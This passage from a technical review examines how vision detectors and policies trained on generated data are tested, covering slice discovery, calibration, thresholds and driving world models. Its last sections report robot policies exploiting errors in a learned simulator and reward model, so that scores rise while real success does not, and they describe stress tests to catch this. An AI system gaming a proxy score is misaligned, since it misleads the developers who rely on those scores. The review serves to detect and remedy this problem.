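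The trend test could also accept a false condition by chance, because it takes the steepest slope in any window of objects with similar scores, and a window can contain as few as five objects. As an alternative, Zhang and colleagues tried a rank correlation with a significance test, which performed about equally well (an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.78 compared with 0.77). The rank correlation seems safer when testing hundreds of conditions.

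### Testing along dimensions chosen in advance

A safety engineer often needs results for conditions that the vehicle's specification already names, such as occlusion or clothing colour. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) provides these by tagging each pedestrian with CLIP and searching every tag and every pair of tags for high error rates.

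Wrong tags dilute these rates. The researchers checked about 60 examples of each tag by hand to estimate its precision, then corrected the error rate with

corrected rate = [e_C · p_N + e_N · (p_C − 1)] / (p_C + p_N − 1)

where e_C and e_N are the detector's error rates on people with and without the tag, and p_C and p_N are the shares of those two groups that the tagger labelled correctly. In Cityscapes, only 56% of the people tagged "young" were young, while 99% of those tagged "adult" were adults. If a detector missed 20% of the first group and 10% of the second, the corrected miss rate for young people would be 28%.

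The correction assumes that the detector's errors are unrelated to the tagger's. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this isn't always true, and both can easily fail on a dark or blurred figure. In a test on portraits with known attributes, a classifier failed to recognise 69% of women in hats as people. The uncorrected estimate was 38% and the corrected one 61%. For beardless people in hats, the corrected estimate was too high, at 69% when the true rate was 51%.

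On the driving dataset BDD100K, a Faster R-CNN detector had an average error rate of about 6%, but the rate was 22% in the worst of the five top-ranked slices, which covered 14% of the pedestrians. The weak slices for this detector and for a segmentation model tested on Cityscapes repeatedly involved occlusion, skin colour and clothing colour. The researchers had removed small pedestrians because their tags were unreliable, so these results don't cover people far from the vehicle. The method can only find weaknesses along dimensions that someone has specified.

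### When a cluster does not match its description

A cluster of errors may consist entirely of cyclists in snow even though the detector handles most cyclists in snow well. Suppose a test set includes 200 such cyclists and the detector misses 20 of them, the same 10% miss rate as for cyclists in general. Software that groups similar errors may put those 20 in one cluster. "Cyclists in snow" describes the cluster accurately, but snow has not raised the miss rate.

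In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) measured how often this kind of mistake happens. They showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 images and asked them to describe where an image model was failing. Some groups came from Domino, some from another slice discovery method, PlaneSpot, and some were random errors. The researchers then collected up to 40 images matching each description and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 points below its average for that object.

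Of the 136 descriptions with enough matching images, 73% were correct for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of a slice's 20 images were no more likely to be correct (60%) than Domino's and PlaneSpot's descriptions overall (61%). The three people who saw a given slice all agreed on its description only a quarter of the time.

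Automatic descriptions of a model's failures can be unreliable. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) reports that between 33% and 62% of Domino's captions, depending on the captioning method, were nonsensical or left out the object in question. One sensible caption was "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom", but the classifier failed on only 10% of new images that matched it. The study's own tool, AdaVision, shows users new images as they refine a description. Models failed on 28% of new images that matched AdaVision's descriptions, compared with 7 to 9% for Domino's. AdaVision users also found that a commercial detector missed stop signs and bicycles partly covered by snow.

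Semantic slicing checks a model systematically by collecting every example that fits a description, whether the model was right or wrong, and measuring the error rate. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool for text that uses a language model to answer a yes-or-no question about each item. Across 26 slices, its best configuration reached an average F1 score of 75.9%. It identified all seven slices on which the tested models did significantly worse, with one false alarm. Slicing 6,000 comments cost at most about $10, compared with an estimated $432 for human annotators.

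A vision-language model can do the same for images, but rare slices need a human check. Suppose 50 of 10,000 road users are in wheelchairs. A tagger that recognises 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else returns 45 wheelchair users and about 100 other people. If the detector misses 60% of wheelchair users and 5% of others, its measured miss rate on the flagged group would be only 22%. Reviewing the 145 flagged people by hand removes the false matches but doesn't recover the five wheelchair users the tagger overlooked, who may also be the hardest to detect.

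The developer should run this check on recordings that were not used to find the cluster. Otherwise, the errors that suggested the description also count as evidence for it.

### What slice discovery cannot find

Slice discovery can group only errors that occur in the test data, so a blind spot stays hidden if the data has no real examples of it, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. A few examples may not be enough either, because VISLIX treats isolated errors as noise and leaves them out of its slices. Suppose handcycles make up 0.1% of road users, the detector misses 60% of them, and the software needs five similar errors to form a cluster. A random test set would need about 13,300 road users for a 90% chance of containing those five errors. A stratified sample could contain them with far fewer road users, but its designers would already have to have thought of including handcycles as a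 group.

Circular validation can hide errors too, if an automatic labeller overlooks the same handcycles as the detector.

The models used for slice discovery can also share the generator's gaps. Several image generators use CLIP's text encoder, and *Know "No" Better* (2025) shows how they can inherit a weakness from it. CLIP handles negation poorly, and so do generators that use its text encoder. Replacing the encoder with an improved one helped those generators follow negative instructions. Similarly, if CLIP places handcycles close to bicycles, a generator that relies on it may draw a bicycle when asked for a handcycle, and Domino may put missed handcycles in a cluster called "bicycles". Eyuboglu and colleagues themselves ask whether embeddings learned from the web make underrepresented groups less likely to appear as weak slices.

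Starting from descriptions doesn't avoid the problem, because a language model has to generate them. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, conditions proposed from the language model's general knowledge reached a score of 0.62 on their own, while those drawn from the images reached 0.21. Better models will help with some of this. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) reports that recent models overlook fewer objects than older ones when describing images. But it counts only objects that people mentioned in their own descriptions, so it provides little evidence about details that people also tend to leave out.

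To reduce the overlap, the developer can repeat the clustering with embeddings from a model that shares neither training data nor components with the generator. People should also look through the errors that fit no cluster, including a random sample of those that seem unremarkable.

### Comparing twin detectors

Once a blind spot is confirmed, the developer still has to find out whether the generated data caused it. The real training data may simply contain too few examples for any detector to learn from. Twin detectors, like those compared for pedestrian groups and rare objects, can separate these explanations because they differ only in whether they trained on generated data. The results on real test images might be:

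| Slice | Missed after real data only | Missed after adding generated data | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclists towing child trailers | 15% | 30% | Generated data made detection worse |
| Handcycles | 60% | 61% | Real examples are scarce, and generated data did not help |
| Excavators | 40% | 25% | Real examples are scarce, and generated data helped |

To allow for chance differences, Shah, Park and colleagues (2022), in *ModelDiff*, compare whole classes of models, each trained many times. For twin detectors, the developer could train five of each kind and calculate a difference for every real object *i*:

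d_i = share of runs with generated data that miss it − share of runs without generated data that miss it

If four of the five detectors trained with generated data miss an object, but only one of the other five misses it, the object's difference is 0.6. Clustering the objects with the largest differences, instead of all the errors, focuses the search on faults that came with the generated data. It can reveal such a fault even when the overall miss rate has improved. Some large differences will be due to chance, so each cluster needs the same retest on new recordings.

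The retest can be fairly small because both detectors process the same objects. Suppose that, of every 100 cyclists with trailers, 20 are missed only by the detector trained with generated data and five only by its twin. Testing about 85 such cyclists would then give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between these two detectors, though repeated training runs are still necessary.

Editing real images can help confirm which feature is responsible. Shah and colleagues did this with classifiers trained with and without data augmentation (random cropping and flipping of the training images). Adding a spider web to unrelated pictures raised confidence in the label "spider" by 15% in models trained with augmentation, but by only 1% in the others. A developer could paste a real trailer behind cyclists in real images. If this raises the miss rate much more in the detector trained with generated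 data, the trailer is probably the cause. Shah and colleagues' full method for finding such features assumes that both models share a training set, so it would need adapting for twins.

As with the pedestrian groups, a clear difference may come from the mix of training data, here a smaller share of trailers, rather than from badly drawn images. To test this, the developer can train a third detector with extra copies of real frames in place of the generated ones, keeping the same mix of object classes and share of trailers. If it also misses about 30% of cyclists with trailers, the changed mix is the likely cause. If it misses about 15%, the generated images are probably the cause, and removing those that contain cyclists should bring the miss rate down.

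The comparison must also match how the developer uses generated data. If generated clips replaced old recordings, the twin should train on the old recordings, or the test will not show how removing them harmed the model.

Twins can also share a blind spot, for example because both started from the same pretrained network or learned from the same faulty labels. The handcycle row shows almost no difference between the twins, yet either detector would miss about six in ten handcycles on the road.

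## Measuring confidence on real edge cases

A detector that never learned to recognise handcycles may report one as a "bicycle" with a confidence of 0.93 or 0.40. The lower figure is easier for the vehicle to handle, because the planning software can slow down or wait for another sensor when a detection is doubtful. This works only if the detector's confidence falls when an object is unfamiliar. Testers can check the detector's calibration and whether it gives lower confidence to out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those in training, than to familiar ones.

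### What an average calibration error hides

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |conf_b − acc_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin *b* and *n* is the total. A detector can return boxes where there is no object, so detection ECE replaces accuracy with precision, the share of boxes in the bin that are correct. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) applies this measure to 3D driving detectors. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes versions that also bin boxes by position or size. These versions show that calibration is generally worse near the edges of the image, where people stepping into the road often first appear.

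Detection ECE ignores missed objects because an object without a predicted box has no confidence score. Developers therefore need to report the miss rate alongside detection ECE.

The average can also hide a serious problem in a small group, as in this example:

| | Detections | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 950 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 1 point |
| Edge cases | 50 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 33 points |

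The detector is wrong about four in ten edge cases while reporting 93% confidence, but the overall error is only 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 33, or 2.6 points.

Wide bins can hide even more miscalibration. If the ordinary detections were right 96% of the time, they would be slightly underconfident. With both groups in one bin, the two errors would partly cancel and the ECE would be only 0.7 points.

With 50 edge cases, the 33-point gap has a 95% range of roughly 19 to 47 points. ECE is a poor measure for such a small slice because chance differences within each bin add up. If 50 detections were spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated detector would have an ECE of about 14 points. The plain difference between average confidence and precision is more reliable, and its sign shows whether the detector is overconfident. Common classes can dominate the average, as *Query2Uncertainty* warns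 for nuScenes, so each class also needs its own figure.

### The first benchmark of models trained on generated images

*Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues, 2024) compared four image classifiers trained on generated images with nine trained on real ones. The models trained on generated images were mostly well calibrated on ImageNet and, to some extent, on a related set that includes cartoons and sketches. Their calibration was worse on ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually difficult photographs. The models trained on real images were also poorly calibrated on ImageNet-A, but generally less so.

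Not every model in the study was well calibrated. In a separate test of prompts, a classifier trained on 16 million generated images had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 28 points when the prompts contained only class names, and 16 points when they also contained captions. ECE measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy but not its direction, so these figures do not show whether the classifier was overconfident or underconfident.

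Singh and colleagues also tested whether confidence could separate ImageNet pictures from unfamiliar photographs of scenes, places and wildlife. They used AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the test of inpainted images, which here is the chance that a random familiar image gets higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one. The last column below gives the share of unfamiliar images that pass when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images.

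| Model and training images | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average AUROC | Unfamiliar images accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, real | 80.1 | 0.86 | 60 |
| ResNet-50, generated | 42.9 | 0.70 | 86 |
| ViT-B, real | 76.8 | 0.84 | 59 |
| ViT-B, generated | 51.0 | 0.74 | 76 |
| MoCo v3, real | 76.7 | 0.87 | 55 |
| SynCLR, generated | 80.5 | 0.88 | 48 |

Like AP, AUROC depends only on ranking, so a developer has to measure calibration as well.

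Accuracy is a large confounder in the first four rows. The models trained on generated images were much less accurate on ImageNet, and when a model does poorly on familiar images, its confidence has less room to fall on unfamiliar ones. The table therefore doesn't show whether generated data would harm the ranking if accuracy were equal.

MoCo v3 and SynCLR are self-supervised, meaning they first learn to represent images without class labels. SynCLR did about as well as the self-supervised models trained on real images, although the best of those, DINOv2, reached 0.91. The researchers trained the final layer of every self-supervised model, including SynCLR, on real ImageNet photographs. That layer produces the confidence scores, so the real data may explain part of SynCLR's good result.

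### Why generated data might cause overconfidence

No published study appears to have compared calibration on real edge cases between driving detectors trained with generated images and those trained without them. The explanations below are therefore hypotheses when applied to driving.

One possible cause is that the labels are too certain. A box in the condition video becomes a "person" label with a probability of 1, even if the generator draws the person as a faint shape in fog. *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (Luo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of label certainty on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. With real images alone, the classifier's ECE was about 13 points. Adding generated images with ordinary labels lowered it to 10.8.

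The researchers then generated images that blended two classes and gave them split labels, such as 60% one class and 40% the other. ECE fell to 5.2 points when the labels matched the blend requested from the generator, and to 1.3 when the researchers corrected the labels using CLIP's image embeddings. This suggests that labeling images as 100% one class is an important cause of overconfidence, but real images are usually labeled that way too. Generated images did not make calibration worse in this experiment.

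Another possible cause is that generated objects are too typical. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that classifiers trained on real photographs recognised generated images fairly easily. A detector trained mostly on easy examples may never learn when to assign low confidence, though the study did not measure confidence.

Generated images also contain little sensor noise. Singh and colleagues added noise, blur, fog and similar disturbances to test images. A ResNet-50 trained on real images kept 66% of its original accuracy, while one trained on generated images kept 34%. They attribute the difference to the lack of such disturbances in generated images, but did not test this by adding disturbances to the training data. They also did not report calibration on the disturbed images, so it is unclear whether the models became overconfident or their confidence fell along with their accuracy.

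A developer could test these explanations with twin detectors by adding realistic sensor noise to the generated frames or using less certain labels for barely visible objects. Each change should narrow the confidence gap on real edge cases if the corresponding explanation is right.

### Later results on real images

Studies since 2024 do not show a consistent effect of generated images on calibration. *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026) found that classifiers trained only on generated images were better calibrated than those trained on real images for pneumonia and kidney stones. On other tasks, the classifiers trained on generated images generally overestimated the risk of disease.

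For driving, *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compared types of detector in clear and bad weather. YOLO detectors had a consistently low ECE, while DETR, a transformer-based detector, had the largest mismatch between confidence and accuracy. Confidence became less reliable as visibility fell.

The clearest warning about fitting confidence to artificial images comes from a spacecraft study, *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (Dolgov, 2026). Dolgov trained models to estimate a satellite's orientation from images made by a conventional renderer, then used 1,000 more rendered images to find an error range around each estimate that would contain the true orientation 90% of the time.

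The ranges worked on new rendered images. On real photographs of a satellite mock-up, the more accurate models' ranges contained the true orientation only 21–38% of the time in diffuse light and 9–15% in harsh, sun-like light. For models trained without altered lighting, the ranges would have had to span about 78% of all possible orientations to restore 90% coverage in harsh light.

Dolgov also updated some of the models' internal statistics using unlabelled real images. This reduced the errors, but coverage in harsh light rose only to 11–20%. The experiment did not involve a learned generator or a driving detector, but the same failure could occur whenever a developer fits confidence to artificial images that differ from what the camera records.

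Circular validation would hide such a failure. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) reports an extreme case, a classifier deliberately trained on correctly labelled generated images and wrongly labelled real ones.

### When generated data improves confidence

Generated images can improve calibration if they are used to adjust a model trained on real data. The usual adjustment is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw class scores z_k by a number *T* before converting them to probabilities:

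p_k = e^(z_k/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence in the top class without changing which class comes first.

Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, tested this on 40 models that assign a class to every pixel of a street image. All 40 had learned from real Cityscapes images. The researchers adapted Stable Diffusion to redraw Cityscapes scenes in new conditions, fitted temperatures on those images, and measured ECE on real images of the same conditions. These are the shares of models that improved:

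| Condition | Models with lower ECE (%) |
|---|---|
| India | 72.5 |
| Night | 90 |
| Fog | 92.5 |
| Snow | 95 |
| Rain | 100 |

Ordinary Cityscapes images worked less well for this purpose than the generated images. Real images of the new conditions worked better, even though they supplied only one temperature per model and the generated images supplied one per class. Any reduction in ECE counts as an improvement in the table, so the table does not show that the models became well calibrated.

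Generated images can also teach a model to reject unknown objects. Du, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dream the Impossible*, looked for training images at the edge of each class in an embedding space linked to Stable Diffusion's text encoder. They sampled points just beyond those images and had the generator turn the points into pictures. They then trained a classifier with the loss

L = L_class + β · L_outlier

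where L_outlier penalises failures to separate the generated outliers from real images and β is a weight.

On 100 ImageNet classes, average AUROC rose from 90.0% with ordinary confidence scores to 92.0%. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the share of unfamiliar images accepted fell from 48% to 39%. The benefit was uneven, and 54% of texture images were still accepted, compared with 13% for a method that measures the distance to the nearest training images.

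Loiseau and colleagues applied a similar idea to road scenes, inserting 42 kinds of object, such as armchairs and zebras, into Cityscapes images to train a method for detecting unknown objects. On real photographs of road anomalies, the method's false positive rate at 95% true positives fell from 11.8% to about 8%. Pasting in objects from real photographs instead gave 8.5%, so the generator was not essential.

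These uses require less of generated images than training a detector does. Temperature scaling fits only one number per model or class, so it can learn almost nothing of a generator's texture. The main requirement is that the model fail about as often on generated images as on real ones. In Loiseau and colleagues' experiments, a set covering many places and kinds of weather improved every model's calibration in rain, even when the set contained no generated rain.

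An outlier doesn't need to look realistic, because even a badly drawn zebra is outside the classes the model knows. Loiseau and colleagues found that hand-picking the best images made no clear difference in training, but it made test results match those on real anomalies more closely. The model could learn to treat traces of inpainting as a sign of an unknown object, but the gain on real photographs shows that it learned more than this shortcut. It may still fail on unknown objects unlike any the generator drew.

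### Fitting the temperature on real data

A developer should fit the final temperature, *T*, on real images that neither the detector nor the generator used in training. For a detector with one raw score *z* per box, the confidence is 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)). The developer chooses the *T* that makes the boxes' correct and incorrect labels most likely, then measures calibration on a separate set of real images. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detection in new conditions, notes that temperature scaling assumes the fitting images resemble those the detector will receive.

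A single temperature can leave edge cases overconfident even when it is fitted to real data. In the example with 950 ordinary cases and 50 edge cases, the best single temperature is about 1.17, assuming every detection has its group's average confidence. This lowers edge-case confidence only from 0.93 to 0.90, which is still 30 points above accuracy. If both groups fall in one bin, the overall ECE drops to 0.2 points, so the detector looks almost perfectly calibrated.

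A temperature fitted only to the edge cases would be about 6.4, which would reduce confidence in the ordinary cases to 0.61. Separate temperatures could solve this, but only if the vehicle can identify which one applies. It can recognise night easily, but not an unusual kind of bicycle. The developer should therefore report the confidence gap for every slice in the stratified test set, including slices where the temperature cannot correct it.

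### Setting thresholds by the cost of a miss

The detector also needs a threshold below which it discards boxes. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, derive one from λ, the number of false alarms the developer would accept to avoid one missed object. If a box has probability *p* of being real, keeping it costs an expected 1 − p false alarms, and discarding it costs λp. The detector should therefore keep the box if

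p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

If missing a pedestrian is as bad as ten false alarms, the threshold is about 9%. Missing a traffic cone is less serious, so the threshold for cones can be higher.

The rule depends on calibrated probabilities. Taylor and colleagues calibrated their probabilities on BDD100K and tested them on fog images from another dataset. Of the boxes near the 9% threshold, 17% were real, so the detector was underconfident and would have discarded some boxes worth keeping. Underconfidence can therefore be as serious a safety problem as overconfidence.

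A threshold chosen in good weather may also fail in other conditions. Taylor and colleagues set a threshold to miss 20% of objects on clear days, but it missed 28–36% at night. Lowering it enough to restore the 20% miss rate produced 43–117 false alarms per image. No threshold could recover the 11–18% of objects for which the detector returned no matching box. Detecting those objects requires better training data, a better detector or another sensor.

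### Rechecking after each change of generator

A new generator, or a new version of the same one, can change the detector's confidence even if its AP stays the same. After retraining, the developer should refit the temperature, repeat the measurements for each slice, and then set the thresholds again. A large rise in the fitted temperature on the same real images is an early sign that the detector has become more overconfident, though the developer needs several training runs to rule out chance.

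The developer should also repeat the unknown-object test with real photographs, since generated outliers may share the new generator's gaps. The developer should hold back some newly recorded edge cases from development until the final check, so that engineers do not gradually tune the detector to them.

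## Testing policies trained or steered by a world model

A policy can learn the wrong action from video in which every frame looks real. If a generated clip shows a vehicle driving toward a pedestrian who never gets closer, driving on looks as safe as braking. Image-quality scores and detector miss rates do not measure this error, so policies need separate tests.

A world model can steer a policy on the road by predicting the outcome of each candidate action so that software can pick the best one. It can also be the simulator in which a policy trains. The driving evidence below is about steering, and the evidence on training comes from robot arms.

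### Survivorship bias in driving logs

Driving logs contain few collisions, partly because crashes are rare and partly because drivers usually brake or swerve in time. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* argues that world models therefore learn what follows a dangerous moment only from cases that ended safely. The logs also contain very few cases in which a driver did not react to a hazard, although a planner needs to predict what would happen then.

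The researchers' new model, which they call a "neutral world model", started as a general video generator. They trained it on 7,700 clips of routine driving and 7,939 clips from a collection of accident videos, of which 6,194 showed crashes. During training, errors in the parts of the image that contain other road users counted more than errors elsewhere. The table puts the accident and van results mentioned earlier beside the study's other comparisons with Vista and GEM:

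| Test | Vista | GEM | Neutral world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real collisions generated, starting 0.5 seconds before impact (100 scenes) | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| False collisions on calm clips from the accident collection (50 clips) | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| False collisions on routine driving clips (100 clips) | at most 1% | at most 1% | at most 1% |
| Average NAVSIM score of the chosen path (200 scenes) | 0.637 | – | 0.783 |
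| Correct choices before the dummy crossed (30 frames) | 100% | – | 90% |
| Correct choices once the dummy was crossing (30 frames) | 30% | – | 100% |

In the accident test, the models had no information about how anyone else would move. Vista and GEM also generated few collisions when the researchers started the prediction 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds before impact. Their low scores when it started half a second before impact are hard to explain by the difficulty of predicting far ahead.

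The models avoided the collisions in four ways. Most often, the recording vehicle left its prescribed path, for example by stopping early. In other clips, the gap never closed because the vehicles moved at matching speeds or the scene froze. These two kinds of failure accounted for nearly two-thirds of all scenes for both Vista and GEM. In the remaining failures, the other road user moved out of the way or vanished.

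Survivorship bias may not fully explain the most common failure. Oefinger and colleagues found that Vista carried out the commanded manoeuvre in only a third of ordinary clips, so it may leave the prescribed path even when there is nothing to avoid. Comparing how often it does so in calm and dangerous scenes would help separate this general weakness from survivorship bias. The study also does not report collision test results for a neutral world model trained without accident videos, which would show how much of the improvement came from those videos.

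The false collision rates on accident-style footage are too uncertain to rank the models, because 8% is only four clips and 2% is one. The calm clips came from early in the accident videos, before the danger developed, so a model that generated a crash whenever two vehicles came close could do well on both tests. Near misses would be a harder test, because the model would have to generate a near miss rather than a crash when given the path that avoided the collision.

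### How a missing collision changes the choice

To choose between two paths, the researchers generated a video for each and scored it with

R = S · (5T + 5P + 2C) / 12

Here *T* rewards a longer time before anything comes close, *P* rewards appropriate progress and *C* rewards comfort. All terms range from 0 to 1. The safety term *S* is 1 unless something comes within half a metre of the vehicle in the generated video. If that happens, *S* drops to 0.5 or less, with lower values the earlier it happens.

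The progress term, *P*, also depends on the world model. If the model predicts a conflict, slowing down scores higher on *P*, and if it doesn't, moving forward scores higher. When the model misses a conflict, this favours driving on in two ways, because *S* stays at 1 and *P* rewards speed. In one frame with a crossing pedestrian dummy, driving on scored 0.06 and braking scored 0.98 with the neutral world model's videos. With Vista's videos, driving on scored 0.75 and braking scored 0.59, so the software chose to drive on.

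For the test on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded driving, the researchers selected 200 scenes in which two policies proposed different paths, one scoring above 0.9 out of 1 and the other below 0.2. Always choosing the better path would have averaged 0.959, and choosing at random would have given between 0.48 and 0.58. The reported averages imply that the neutral world model led to the better path in roughly 77–82% of scenes, and Vista in 58–66%. Most driving decisions do not offer one clearly good option and one clearly bad one, so the benefit in ordinary driving is probably smaller.

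The van trials used six recorded drives, with five decision frames before the dummy began to cross and five afterwards. The neutral world model made three mistakes, each time braking one frame too early. Always braking would also have scored 100% during the crossing but 0% beforehand, so judging a model requires the results from both stages.

These trials are small. The ten frames come from one drive, so they are not independent, and the van was moving at only about 2 to 4 metres per second. A human drove, and the researchers ran the models on the recordings afterwards. They counted the driver's action as correct, but nobody tried the alternative, so its outcome is unknown. The neutral world model also needs about 23 seconds to generate one clip, which is far too long to steer a moving vehicle.

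In the accident test, reviewers judged by eye whether each generated clip showed a collision. They did not know which model had made the clip, which reduces bias, but the study does not report how often they agreed with each other.

### From choosing actions to training policies

None of these experiments trained a policy on generated video. To test whether the neutral world model is also better for training, researchers could start with two identical policies and train one inside Vista and the other inside the neutral world model, using the same real data and number of steps. They could also train a third policy directly on the accident recordings to see whether generating new video adds anything.

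All three would then need tests on scenes that neither world model generated, such as dummies crossing a closed track and crashes in a conventional physics simulator. The researchers should count both collisions and needless braking, because a policy trained on false collisions could make the car brake so readily that other drivers hit it from behind.

A world model that improves action selection does not necessarily improve policy training. A planner comparing two proposed paths is exposed only to the model errors that affect those paths, whereas a policy in training tries many actions and repeats whatever scores well, even when the high score comes from a model error.

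### How a policy exploits a learned simulator

*World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) warns that a learned simulator may be useful for ranking policies but unsafe for optimizing them. To see why, suppose every policy really succeeds 60% of the time, and the simulator's score for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest score among six policies would average about 66%, and the highest among 1,000 about 76%. Reinforcement learning can inflate scores further, because it moves the policy towards actions that score well, including those that do so only because the simulator is wrong.

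*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines the problem precisely. Let J(π) be a policy's expected score in reality and Ĵ(π) its expected score in the world model. The world model is exploitable if there are two policies for which

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

so that the world model prefers the policy that is worse in reality. The paper proves that such a pair almost always exists when the policy can vary freely, unless the world model ranks all policies as reality does. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions. It does not show that training will find such a pair, or that the real loss will be large. For short enough predictions, the paper also guarantees that no reversal exceeds a chosen size.

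On a robot arm, the error might be a false contact, in which a cube follows a gripper that closed beside it. An obstacle might also vanish, making a blocked movement look possible. The reward model, which judges success from the video, might count some failures as successes. Suppose a policy succeeds 40% of the time and the reward model accepts 25% of its failures, so the measured success rate is 55%. If training shifts the policy towards failures that the reward model accepts 90% of the time, the measured rate rises to 94% while the true rate is still 40%.

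In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observed a gap of this kind while training robot policies inside a video world model. Success kept rising in the generated video but lagged in LIBERO, a separate software benchmark. The gap narrowed after they retrained the world model on recordings of the improved policy.

In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) found a problem in robotics similar to the missing collisions. World models trained on human demonstrations, which mostly show successful attempts, often generated a success when the real attempt had failed. When they optimized a policy inside such a model, the policy exploited these errors and its success rate on the real robot fell.

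In several runs, however, Yin and colleagues saw policies exploit the generated world with nonsensical actions but still work well on the robot. They suggest that the policies took those actions in situations that never arose in reality. A strange-looking generated run is therefore a reason to test the policy on hardware, but it does not show that the policy will fail there.

### Remedies and hardware results

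One remedy is to train the world model on more failures. Yin and colleagues let a robot arm play with objects for 30 hours while a vision-language model proposed tasks. The recordings contained many missed grasps, slips and collisions. The team compared a world model trained on six hours of play with one trained on six hours of demonstrations. The two predicted successful attempts about equally well, but the play model had a lower visual error on missed grasps (0.066 versus 0.080).

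They then optimized policies inside the play-trained model and ran each saved version 20 times on the real arm. Real success improved by up to 65% across two tasks. They also left the original policy's network unchanged and trained a small second network to choose the random noise that the original policy turns into actions. This probably limits exploitation, because the robot can only take actions that the original policy could already produce. Even so, training for too long could lower real success.

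Another remedy is to keep generated runs short. If each generated segment has a 2% chance of a serious error, a run of ten segments has an 18% chance of containing at least one, and a run of 50 has a 64% chance. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier systems that limited prediction length for this reason.

Jiang and colleagues shortened some runs by starting them from recorded moments just before the policy usually failed. On two groups of LIBERO tasks, their full method reached 82.5% success, compared with 79.7% when every run started from the beginning. Updating the world model with recordings from the improved policy made a larger difference. The full method trained the world model on 2,500 recordings, 1,000 of them from the improved policy. When all 2,500 came from the original policy, success was 77.5%.

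On two real robot arms, they compared the full method with WMPO, an earlier method that trains in a world model without these safeguards. Each figure comes from 90 trials, 30 on each of three tasks:

| Robot arm | Original policy | After WMPO | After WoVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka Panda | 51.1% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| AgileX Piper | 15.5% | 18.9% | 28.9% |

WMPO's gain on the Piper is three more successes in 90 trials, which could easily be chance. WoVR's gains are larger, but WoVR also uses a different video generator from WMPO, so the comparison does not show how much its safeguards contributed.

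*WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to longer tasks. If a policy completes each of four stages 70% of the time, only 34% of runs reach the last stage, and they reach it after a long stretch of generated video. *WoVR+* instead started a quarter of the runs at each stage, from recorded states, and rewarded each stage separately. A real robot's success rate at packing a phone rose from 30% to 75%.

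They also changed how the policy explores, using the same random noise for a whole sequence of steps. Adding separate noise to each step had made the arm jitter, and the world model predicted jittery movements poorly. Sharing the noise kept the movement smooth without making the variations smaller.

One simplification in WoVR+ could hide contact errors. The simulator feeds the policy the commanded joint positions as if the arm had reached them, but a real arm blocked by an object would not reach them. A test with a blocked gripper would show whether this matters for a given task.

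*HaWMPO* (2026) gives less weight to action sequences when a separate model rates the generated video as unreliable. That model also needs testing, because the policy could learn to exploit errors the model misses.

Policies can also learn from generated video by imitation. A person controlling the simulated robot can discard a run in which an object vanishes, but an optimizer would not. Some policies still perform worse when trained this way, such as π0.5 in experiments by Wang, Syed and colleagues.

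### An order for the tests

A developer can begin by replaying real episodes whose outcomes are known, which requires no new policy. The world model receives the first frame and the recorded actions from each episode, and reviewers compare the generated ending with the real one. The set should include failures, successes and near misses, with separate results for events such as slips, missed grasps and side collisions. Because generation is partly random, each episode needs to be generated several times.

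The next test uses pairs of safe and unsafe actions from the same starting point. A recording shows the result of only one action, so the developer has to stage the other with a dummy, a resettable robot task or a physics simulator. In some pairs, braking or stopping should be the wrong choice. For each pair, the developer checks whether the world model and reward model together give the better action a higher score. If they don't, the developer can replace the generated video with the real one to find out which model caused the error.

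The third step is an optimization stress test. The developer deliberately trains a policy in the world model for longer than planned, saves it at intervals and tests each version in an independent simulator. The results might be:

| Training rounds | Success in the world model | Success in the independent simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 48% |
| 100 | 70% | 63% |
| 200 | 83% | 67% |
| 400 | 95% | 55% |

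The last version scores best in the world model, but the independent simulator shows that training should have stopped at around 200 rounds. Reviewers should then watch the highest-scoring runs from round 400, which are the most likely to show what the policy is exploiting. The developer can recreate these situations on a real robot, add the recordings to the world model's training data and repeat the test.

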